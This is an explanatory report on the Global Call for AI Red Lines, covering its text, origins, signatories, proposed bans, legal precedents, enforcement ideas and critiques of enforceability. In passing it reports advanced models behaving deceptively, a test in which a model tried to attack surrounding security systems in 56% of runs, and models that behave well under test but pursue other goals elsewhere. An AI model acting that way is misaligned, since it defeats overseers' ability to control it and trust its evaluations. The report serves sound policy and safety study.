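# The Global Call for AI Red Lines

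## What did the Global Call ask for, and who signed it?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter urging governments to agree on international limits on artificial intelligence by the end of 2026. Two non-profits and a university research centre published it on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when national leaders meet in New York. More than 200 people signed it at launch, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of 5 December 2026, the deadline is less than four weeks away.

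On the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers define a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour judged too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Most regulation, by contrast, lets a company go ahead once it has met certain conditions.

The definition covers two kinds of ban. A use red line restricts people and organisations. For example, a police force may not use AI for mass surveillance, even if the software is capable of it. A behaviour red line restricts what the system itself may do, whoever gives the instructions, so the burden falls on the developer. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article that the OECD's AI policy site published on launch day, adds that developers should have to prove before deployment that a system will stay within its behaviour red lines, since no fine can reverse a permanent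 loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

### The text and the deadline

The letter has four paragraphs and fewer than 200 words. The signatories first grant that AI has "immense potential to advance human wellbeing". They then list the risks they expect AI to worsen as it surpasses human abilities: engineered pandemics, disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people, including children, threats to national and international security, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. Most are harms that people might cause with AI, or that a society might suffer if it adopts AI quickly.

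In the second paragraph, the signatories write that some advanced models have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, yet developers keep giving them more freedom to act. They add that many experts, including some who build the technology, expect "meaningful human control" to become harder to exert in the coming years.

In its last two paragraphs, the Call asks governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", meaning limits precise enough for an independent party to check whether a developer or state is keeping to them. The agreement should build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary promises, and hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. It should be in place, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

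The letter contains no list of red lines. The organisers put examples on the website, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, but said the campaign endorses none in particular. Scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions.

The organisers argue for a 2026 deadline because delay leaves less room for technical and political intervention while the risk of cross-border harm grows. They cite a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts forecast when AI might become able to copy itself and spread across the internet unaided. The earliest date was late 2025 and the median was 2027. They also cite developers' own assessments of how much their newest models could help someone misuse biology, which ranged from medium at Anthropic to high at OpenAI.

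The letter asks for red lines to be in operation by its deadline, but the organisers' suggested timetable only calls for talks to open by the end of 2026. This would happen through either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers of willing states to launch them. Governments could follow the timetable exactly and still miss the deadline.

Sources differ on the wording of the demand. The Verge's launch-day report, *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*, quoted a demand for an "international political agreement", and the OECD article used the same phrase, but the word "political" was missing from the campaign's site in July 2026. It probably wasn't removed in a later edit, because the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a signatory, copied out the key sentence in *AI red lines* on launch day with only "international agreement". The February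 2026 version of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also has the shorter phrase. The longer one may have come from material the organisers gave to journalists and partners, though nobody seems to have explained the difference.

The word matters because diplomats usually use "political agreement" to mean a declaration without legal force, while an international agreement can be a treaty. The letter leaves this open, since it uses neither "binding" nor "treaty". Supporters have often read it as a call for a binding agreement. The Nigerian press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, for example, announced in *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* that it was asking for a binding agreement. The organisers leaned towards the same reading in their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025),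 which warns of escalating risks without "binding international rules".

### From Beijing to New York

Scientists had been drafting AI red lines for some time before the campaign began. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, held its second session in Beijing. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. (The Turing Award is computing's highest honour.) They named five things AI systems should not do:

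- copy or improve themselves autonomously
- seek power
- assist in the development of weapons, including biological and chemical ones
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

The Beijing group asked developers for more proof of safety than the Global Call later would. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* put the onus on developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. It also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the research group FAR.AI. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of policy, but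 it showed that the subject could be raised in Beijing. A third IDAIS meeting, in Venice that September, turned to enforcement. Participants put emergency preparedness first among their three proposals, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

At least six of the Beijing signatories later signed the Global Call: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue Lan, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang.

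The Global Call also built on corporate commitments made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Twenty technology organisations eventually signed these voluntary commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Global Call's two lead organisers, argued at its launch that nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none, which puts more careful companies at a disadvantage. The letter's call for "shared thresholds" addresses this concern.

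Segerie runs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the Paris non-profit that started the campaign. CeSIA does technical research and advises policymakers. Its first partner was The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014 that advises governments on AI. Niki Iliadis, The Future Society's director of global AI governance, is the campaign's other lead organiser. The third organising group at launch was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley, to study how to make powerful AI systems reliably beneficial. By July 2026, the campaign's website listed only CeSIA and The Future Society as managing the campaign.

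Work on the text began around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and took about seven months. Respondents to a public consultation before the summit, and civil society groups in a separate poll, had named clear and enforceable red lines among their priorities. Some of Segerie's team thought they could finish the text within ten days of the summit. Segerie expected it to take longer, but by his own account he was still wrong by an order of magnitude.

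The organisers timed the call's release for the UN's 80th anniversary. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, announced it on the morning of 22 September 2025 in a speech to the General Assembly's commemorative meeting. She urged governments to define what AI should never be allowed to do. The setting was favourable because the Assembly had voted a month earlier to create a scientific panel and a global forum on AI. PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) noted that three international AI summits had until then produced only non-binding pledges.

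Three days later the organisers presented the letter at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters that two co-founders of The Future Society had started. Iliadis asked the panel whether red lines would stop innovation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and compared the task to the diplomacy that averted the worst outcomes of nuclear technology. He also described the call as "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, which was true among its signatories. Ministers and officials from Finland, Singapore, South Korea and India spoke at the same event in general terms about human rights, public trust, safety and access.

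### The signatories

The campaign's own totals show moderate growth over ten months.

| | Launch, September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent individuals | 200+ | 300+ |
| Organisations | 70+ | 90+ |
| Former heads of state or ministers | 9 | 11 |
| Prize winners | 10 Nobel laureates | 15 Nobel or Turing recipients |

The organisers changed what they were counting, so the last row does not show five new laureates. Nine of the people featured on the site won a Nobel Prize in their own name, and three others, Bengio, Yao and Joseph Sifakis, won Turing Awards. The total of 15 apparently also includes three people who had a part in Peace Prizes awarded to organisations. Ahmet Üzümcü accepted the 2013 prize for the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini served on the UN's climate science panel.

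The leaders who signed the Global Call had left office, though some early coverage described the signatories as "world leaders", as in Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Four of the featured leaders are former heads of state or government: Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Enrico Letta of Italy and Francisco Sagasti of Peru. Most of the other featured leaders are former ministers, such as Yanis Varoufakis of Greece and Audrey Tang of Taiwan.

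The laureates include the economists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart; Jennifer Doudna, who co-developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR; and Hinton and John Hopfield, who shared the physics prize for work behind modern AI. Two signatories, Ressa and Bengio, have since become co-chairs of the United Nations scientific panel on AI.

Some serving politicians signed, but they were legislators rather than ministers. They include Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, listed as the California state senator who wrote that state's AI safety legislation. By May 2026 the campaign's full list, *Individual Signatories*, included at least eight members of the European Parliament. It also included students, schoolteachers and a parish priest, so "prominent figures" describes the people at the top of the list better than those further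 down.

The Chinese signatories are probably the most useful diplomatically, since an agreement without China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. Yao and Xue Lan are at Tsinghua University, where Xue is dean of Schwarzman College. Yi Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which signed as an institution. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, also signed as institutions. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, signed as an individual.

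Individuals from the American and British labs signed, but the labs themselves did not. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), an AFP report, highlighted the scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Senior signatories include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind principal scientist Ian Goodfellow, and Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton. Based on the affiliations in the May 2026 list, at least 18 signatories worked at Google DeepMind, nine at Anthropic and six at OpenAI, many of them in safety research.

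These signatures do not commit the companies. The website takes signatures from individuals and organisations separately, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are not among the organisations. Pachocki's signature is evidence of what OpenAI's chief scientist wants governments to do, but OpenAI could lobby against the same measures without breaking any promise. In the Seoul commitments, by contrast, the companies themselves made the pledge but kept control of its content. Even individual signatories to the Global Call make only a loose commitment, because the campaign endorses no particular red line. Marcus signed despite objecting to the claim that AI could "soon" far surpass human abilities and disagreeing about what current models are really doing.

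The list of signatories does not include the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, or any serving head of government. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, pointed out that Altman and Amodei had backed an earlier statement on AI risk, and that Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Jackson attributes their absence to the Global Call's demand for binding regulation, which AI companies tend to resist while accepting voluntary promises. This is plausible and fits the companies' record of resisting government rules, but Jackson is inferring the three men's motives.

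### Why the letter does not mention extinction

The earlier statement was the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Global Call does not use the word "extinction".

Some of the people most worried about AI noticed at once that the letter did not mention extinction. One reader of Segerie's announcement, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates* (2025), welcomed the campaign but was disappointed by the omission. Segerie replied that the organisers had hesitated for a long time but deliberately left the word out because including it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". They instead warned about the loss of meaningful human control, reasoning that it comes before most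 of the worst scenarios, including extinction. Advisers and early signatories had also told them that policymakers find loss of control a more concrete idea.

Other readers mostly accepted this, though one preferred to talk about disempowerment because extinction is more speculative and invites the charge of science fiction. The website's examples also leave out superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in general, and a harder question was whether this might reinforce the impression that it isn't a serious subject. Segerie answered that the proposed ban on AI systems improving themselves is aimed at the precursors of superintelligence. That answer deals with what a treaty might cover, but not really with the worry about whether people will take the subject seriously.

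Outsiders cannot check whether the word would have lost the Global Call as many signatures as Segerie believed. He had spoken to the people concerned, which is some evidence for his view. The lists of signatories also offer some support, since Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement, while the Global Call drew former presidents but not the chief executives. However, the texts differ in more than one word. The 2023 statement was meant to open up discussion and contains no measure, deadline or instruction to governments, so an executive risked little by signing it. Hinton, Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song signed both.

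## What red lines did it suggest, and who would enforce them?

The letter endorses no specific red line, but the FAQ on its website gives examples of limits that the organisers think many governments could accept.

### One ban seen from two sides

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists impersonation as both a use red line and a behaviour red line. The use red line forbids people from directing an AI system to impersonate someone. The system may be able to copy a person's voice convincingly, but whoever orders the copy breaks the rule. Under the behaviour red line, the system itself must never claim to be human or suggest that it has a physical presence, even if the user tells it to pretend. Its safeguards must also withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them.

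The use rule and the behaviour rule each cover cases that the other misses. A fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice to order a bank transfer breaks the use rule. A companion chatbot that, without being asked to lie, tells a user it is a woman living nearby breaks the behaviour rule.

The two kinds of ban also need different enforcement. In March 2025, Stuart Russell and other members of a World Economic Forum council wrote that governments would typically enforce red lines on the use of AI as they do other rules on human conduct, by penalising violations after the fact. Red lines on the behaviour of AI systems might also need design requirements that developers must meet before release.

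### The eight examples at launch

The organisers published four examples of each kind in September 2025.

| Example | Kind | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Use | Giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons or make critical command decisions |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying or using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
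| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character |
| Human impersonation | Use | Using or deploying systems that make people believe they are dealing with a human, without disclosing that they are AI |
| Malicious cyber use | Behaviour | Releasing, without control, AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks |
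| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons, or that violate the biological and chemical weapons treaties |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination principle | Behaviour | Developing systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control |

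All four behaviour red lines restrict developers, but at different stages. The cyber and weapons examples forbid release or deployment, so a company could build a model that helps design pathogens if it kept the model in-house. The self-replication and termination examples forbid development itself, so building a model that could copy itself without permission would be illegal even if the model never did so.

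The organisers credit the self-replication example to Chinese and American scientists, but their wording is weaker than that of the Beijing statement of March 2024. The IDAIS signatories wrote that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without human "approval and assistance", and they included creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The Global Call's version requires only authorisation. The difference matters for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and each generation speeds up the next. A company could authorise the whole process without crossing the red line. One reader of Segerie's launch announcement raised a similar concern, that a person who merely rubber-stamps an AI's decisions might not slow the process much.

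The signatories warn of some dangers that the examples do not cover, such as mass unemployment. The organisers also left out defamation and discrimination, which Russell and the other council members had considered as red lines. Both are hard to ban globally because countries define them differently.

### What the organisers added

By July 2026 the list had two more red lines on uses of AI. The first, on children's safety, would forbid using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or to draw minors into hidden or manipulative interactions. It would also require developers of AI for children to assess the effects on children's rights before release and keep monitoring afterwards, a requirement that is ordinary conditional regulation rather than a red line.

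The other addition, on superhuman persuasion, would forbid deploying AI that is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and is used to manipulate large populations at once, for example in an election. Both conditions have to hold, so a propaganda campaign run with an AI of ordinary persuasive ability would not break this rule, and neither would a superhumanly persuasive system that sells cars to one customer at a time.

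The organisers also expanded the cyber example, which now covers at least three things:

- mass attacks that trick people into giving up passwords and that a novice could run with AI's help
- attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that an AI carries out alone from start to finish
- finding and exploiting zero-days, flaws that a software maker does not yet know about, consistently faster than defenders can patch them

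This is more useful to a regulator than the original wording, which covered agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure but did not specify which kinds of attack would count.

The additions probably came from expert workshops that the organisers held after the launch. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has a chapter on large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety, and another on cyber risks. It also has a chapter on AI that controls critical infrastructure autonomously, but the FAQ still had no separate red line on that in July 2026.

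### Which precedents are law?

The organisers cite a range of existing rules and promises that they say governments could build on. Only some of these are law, and the laws mostly cover uses of AI rather than loss of control.

The EU AI Act is the strongest precedent. It binds companies and public bodies that sell, supply or use AI in the EU, though it exempts military and national security systems. Article 5 bans several practices, including subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and some forms of live facial recognition. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that regulators had not announced any enforcement action about a year after the bans took effect. Responsibility for enforcement was split among many authorities, sometimes several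 in one country.

The EU has since lengthened the list. On 2 December 2026, it began banning AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). This makes part of the campaign's children's safety example law in the EU. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky explained in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

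The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is open to countries outside Europe. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. The most recent, Albania, signed in June 2026. Signing does not make the treaty binding, and the database lists only the EU as having ratified it, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, before it enters into force.

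Even if it were in force, the convention would not supply many red lines. Governments that join only have to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on AI that is incompatible with human rights, so the OECD article overstates the obligation when it describes the convention as including a moratorium. Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but they can choose how to deal with other private companies. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles directly to those companies, while the EU will rely on the AI Act.

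The exemptions matter more for the Global Call. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) explains that the convention does not cover activities that protect national security, or research on systems not yet available to the public. The first exemption excludes most of what the nuclear and weapons examples cover, and the second excludes the period when a developer would first discover that a model can replicate itself. Governments also oversee their own compliance. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each party must set up or designate a mechanism for this, which falls far short of international inspection.

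The other two precedents are voluntary. In 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that calls for an end to AI-based social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation has unusually wide support, but it creates no legal duty and no penalty. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

In 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, so a later president could drop it. It is still a valuable precedent because it shows that the two leading AI powers can agree on a limit in such a sensitive area.

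The organisers say the two countries have already accepted the principle in their nuclear example, but this is only partly true because the example also covers other critical command decisions. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation to the Pugwash movement of scientists concerned with arms control, divided nuclear command into five functions: monitoring threats, planning, deciding whether to use weapons, keeping control of forces and carrying out orders. Many countries have promised in some form to keep a human "in the loop", but Lin asked what that phrase means. A president with minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning would be in the loop, but might have little basis for questioning the warning.

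The precedents for the self-replication and termination examples are even weaker, because neither binds a government or a company. The organisers trace the self-replication example to the IDAIS statement and the termination example to the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document that experts and civil society groups endorsed. The companies' Seoul commitments cover severe risks from frontier AI, but they are also voluntary.

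### Who would enforce the red lines?

The organisers propose three levels of enforcement, since no world authority for AI exists. A ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on the ban in a binding treaty. Because the same rule applies in every member country, a company cannot escape it by moving to a more lenient one.
2. Each government writes the ban into its own law and sets up a regulator. The regulator licenses advanced AI systems, orders safety audits and imposes severe penalties on companies that break the rule.
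3. An international technical body develops standard methods for the audits. It then checks for itself whether systems from any company or country comply.

At the second level, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose. The OECD article compares this to nuclear power, where an operator must prove that the chance of failure is extremely low before switching on a plant. The regulator sets the standard according to how much protection the public needs, even if nobody in the industry yet knows how to meet it. The article concedes that developers of many current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Applied strictly, the rule would keep those models off the market.

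The model for the third level is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities. The organisers suggest that the International Network of AI Safety and Security Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI, could do some of the work. The network has relevant technical expertise, but China was not a founding member and so might not accept it as impartial.

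The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI agency. Its compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency would need its compulsory inspections to focus on the leading AI countries, because the systems most likely to cross a red line are there. The IAEA also cannot punish a state that cheats. It reports the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

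The organisers do not explain what would happen to a country that refused to join or broke the rules. The IDAIS scientists addressed this in 2024 by proposing that governments register the most powerful models and training runs, and that a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules. The market condition would give countries a commercial reason to comply, but only if the largest markets took part.

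### Does arms control show that it can work?

The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because even rival governments want to avoid a disaster that would cross borders. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which the superpowers negotiated during the Cold War.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor example. It had no means of verification when governments signed it in 1972, and the Soviet Union went on to expand its biological weapons programme in secret. The United States, which had already given up its own offensive weapons, did not press for inspections, partly because it expected Moscow to refuse them. Some former Soviet biologists later said intelligence officers had led them to believe the Americans were probably cheating too. If that account is right, inspections might have given each side a reason to believe the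 other was complying, as well as catching violations.

A reader raised this history soon after the launch. Segerie replied that the organisers knew about it and had called for verification and enforcement because of it. That's a fair answer, since the text includes both "verifiable" and "robust enforcement mechanisms". He also said he would see about adding a caveat to the FAQ. In July 2026 the organisers were still citing the convention as proof that cooperation is possible, without mentioning the Soviet violations.

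They had, however, added a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. That is everything member states declared, though it excludes any stockpiles that governments hid. Even so, the OPCW shows that states will let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret facilities if their rivals have to do the same.

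Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch workers destroy it, but a trained model would be harder to check because its owner could delete one copy of the files in front of them and keep another elsewhere. The OPCW may also help more directly, because in March 2026 it published a report that begins to list how people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. The organisers see this as a starting point for a red line drafted by specialists.

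Even without counting negotiations, both weapons treaties also took longer than the 15 months the letter gave governments for the whole process. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force about three years after it opened for signature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took about four.

The organisers' remaining option is to start without the great powers. They point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which smaller states and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. These cases show that a determined group of countries can write binding law. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so it binds none of the governments that have the weapons. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, because most frontier AI developers are based in those two countries.

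## Are the suggested red lines clear enough to enforce?

A regulator can enforce a red line only if it can tell when someone has crossed it. Soon after the launch, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued on the forum that most of the suggested red lines fail this test.

### Habryka's objection

In a comment on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a running thread of Segerie's posts, Habryka wrote that he was "overall glad about this project" but that none of the lines seemed "very red" to him. By a red line he meant a clear threshold, and regulators would take drastic action once someone crossed it.

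He thought that several of the examples describe things that already happen. People already use AI for mass surveillance, and many systems already pass as human. Current models also give at least a little help with biological weapons, so a ban on any help would outlaw them today. He saw no natural threshold for self-replication, because models keep scoring higher on the relevant tests.

Habryka's argument is weak against red lines on AI uses. Governments ban fraud even though it is common, and they could ban mass surveillance in the same way once they had defined it. The nuclear red line is already fairly clear, at least on launch authority. The argument is stronger against red lines on AI behaviour. A ban on systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons could cover anything from a textbook explanation to a full laboratory protocol, and developers need to know how much help is allowed.

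Habryka then made up three red lines of his own, which would ban AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, AI that communicates anything inaccurate, and AI development that takes water from communities with a shortage. He considered all three terrible policies but could not see how they differed in form from the examples on the website. If so, nobody can sensibly support red lines in general. The organisers must have had a narrower set of policies in mind, and Habryka feared that people had signed up to "drastically different things" and would quarrel over it later.

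There is some evidence that signatories don't all hold the same view of the call. Marcus signed with reservations about the text, Media Rights Agenda thought it was backing a binding agreement, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines warns above its FAQ that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

### Does an arbitrary threshold work?

Segerie replied that putting a specific red line in the letter would have been "likely suicidal" for the project. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, which CeSIA published in November 2025, gives an example of how a red line could do harm. OpenAI was afraid to release GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

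He described the letter as a first step, with the choice of red lines to follow. He also disagreed that the demand was generic, because the letter asks for international prohibitions with shared thresholds, which goes further than asking companies to run tests. A treaty could state each prohibition in general terms, and a technical body could then set measurable definitions and update them as the science changed. The EU already does something similar by supplementing its AI Act with a more flexible code of practice. But the technical body would then decide how much each ban forbids, so when governments set up the body and chose its members, they would have the argument that Habryka predicted.

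Segerie replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. For example, no natural standard defines how safe a nuclear plant must be, so the regulator picks a figure, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per plant per year. It could as easily have picked one ten times higher or lower.

A nuclear regulator can at least partly check whether plants meet a limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 plant-years. Suppose 100 plants run for 30 years, or 3,000 plant-years. If each plant is exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3, and the chance of seeing none is about 74%. If the plants are ten times more dangerous, the expected number is 3 and the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore be good evidence that the plants are not ten times over the limit, but not that they are within it. Engineers can estimate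 the risk more precisely by measuring how often pumps, valves and other parts fail.

Frontier AI has no comparable record. Developers replace their models within months, and a good record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, so a million copies running for a year are not a million independent trials. And if the catastrophe is a permanent loss of control, the first recorded case would come too late to be useful.

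Tests are a partial substitute. If a model gets through 30,000 independent trials without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 trials. But this rate is per trial, not per year, and it applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use. In one set of tests, OpenAI tempted its models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and its successor Astra never did. These results help compare the two models, but nobody could convert them into a yearly chance of catastrophe.

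A record of near misses might come closer to an enforceable test if developers had to report them to an independent body. It could count, for example, attempts at unauthorised access per million real tasks. CeSIA would like AI to meet at least the standard of civil aviation, where regulators allow about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. But it describes the state of the art in AI risk modelling as "bad". A threshold can be arbitrary, as Segerie says, but someone has to be able to measure whether a system meets it.

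### Defining a violation and proving there won't be one

The organisers had acknowledged much of this on launch day, in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The article suggests drawing two boundaries for each red line, one around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and one around behaviour that is definitely not. Experts would then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them until little of it remained.

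"Power-seeking" is the article's hard case because ordinary behavior can fit the term. An AI system that answers persuasively gains some influence over the user, and one that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task gains resources. The article tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This might still cover an agent that installs useful software, so whether an action counts would depend mostly on how "substantially" is interpreted.

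The article argues that self-replication should be an easier case because copying involves identifiable actions. But according to the 2026 essay *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, discussions of whether AI has crossed this line keep turning into disputes over what counts as self-replication. When someone showed Segerie a paper on self-replicating models, he replied that it proved self-replication was possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. A treaty would have to state whether it bans systems that can self-replicate in principle or only those that can do so at full scale on the internet.

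Proving compliance is harder. The article concedes that developers of current language models probably cannot do it, for two reasons. First, they cannot trace why a model produces a given output, so they cannot make precise, high-confidence statements about what it will do. Second, even if they could, the analysis would probably show that the model crosses the red line, because models learn by imitating people and people do not always behave safely.

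Testing a sample of prompts does not solve this, because attackers search for a prompt that works. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests may not stop someone who can try thousands of variations.

### The follow-up workshops

The organisers took these problems to a series of workshops. One of the best documented took place in London on 4 December 2025, as part of The Future Society's Athens Roundtable. According to the society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the 76 participants were experts from 16 countries, including people from governments, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. They met privately, under a rule against attributing remarks to speakers. In small groups they named risks that nobody should be allowed to take, then discussed whether a ban on each would be politically feasible, measurable and clearly defined.

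The Future Society's staff analysed anonymised transcripts afterwards. They describe the red lines in the report as ideas that "gathered notable support", and do not claim full consensus. They give no vote counts, so readers cannot tell whether ten people or sixty supported a proposal.

Some of the proposals are more precise than the website's examples. Participants discussed banning AI systems from updating their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, while in use. They also discussed denying advanced models access to the hardware that runs them and to large financial services. An inspector could check for any of these. But the ban on updating weights would allow recursive self-improvement if engineers trained each successor in the usual way. The proposal on weapons was as broad as before. It would forbid AI from giving any information that can help develop them, so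 it is open to Habryka's objection about small amounts of help.

Participants had one practical idea for measuring such things, an uplift study, which they applied to manipulation. Researchers compare how well people do a task alone, how well they do it with AI, and how well the AI does it by itself. A regulator could then set a limit on the difference. The same design would suit the weapons example, though researchers could not let volunteers finish the task.

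The obstacles they listed include several that better wording would not remove:

- AI already helps to improve AI, and the process is continuous, so any limit on it would look arbitrary.
- A model may behave well under test and pursue other goals elsewhere.
- An inspector can confirm that a human approved a military decision, but not that the human thought about it.
- Governments may exempt themselves on grounds of national security.

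Several participants also argued that the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" of psychological harm could mean that nobody acts on such harm, since the effects are often delayed and vary from person to person. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's call for verifiable red lines. Other participants warned that red lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic. Both groups may be right, but about different harms. Participants broadly agreed that governments should build on existing laws, procurement rules and coalitions rather than wait for an ambitious treaty, and there was strong support for compulsory independent testing before release.

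CeSIA planned a workshop to propose consensus thresholds for the red lines at the February 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The organisers list it among the six workshops they held in six months, but as of July 2026 their FAQ still gave no numerical threshold for any red line.

They do report agreement on subjects. They write that the same six risk domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

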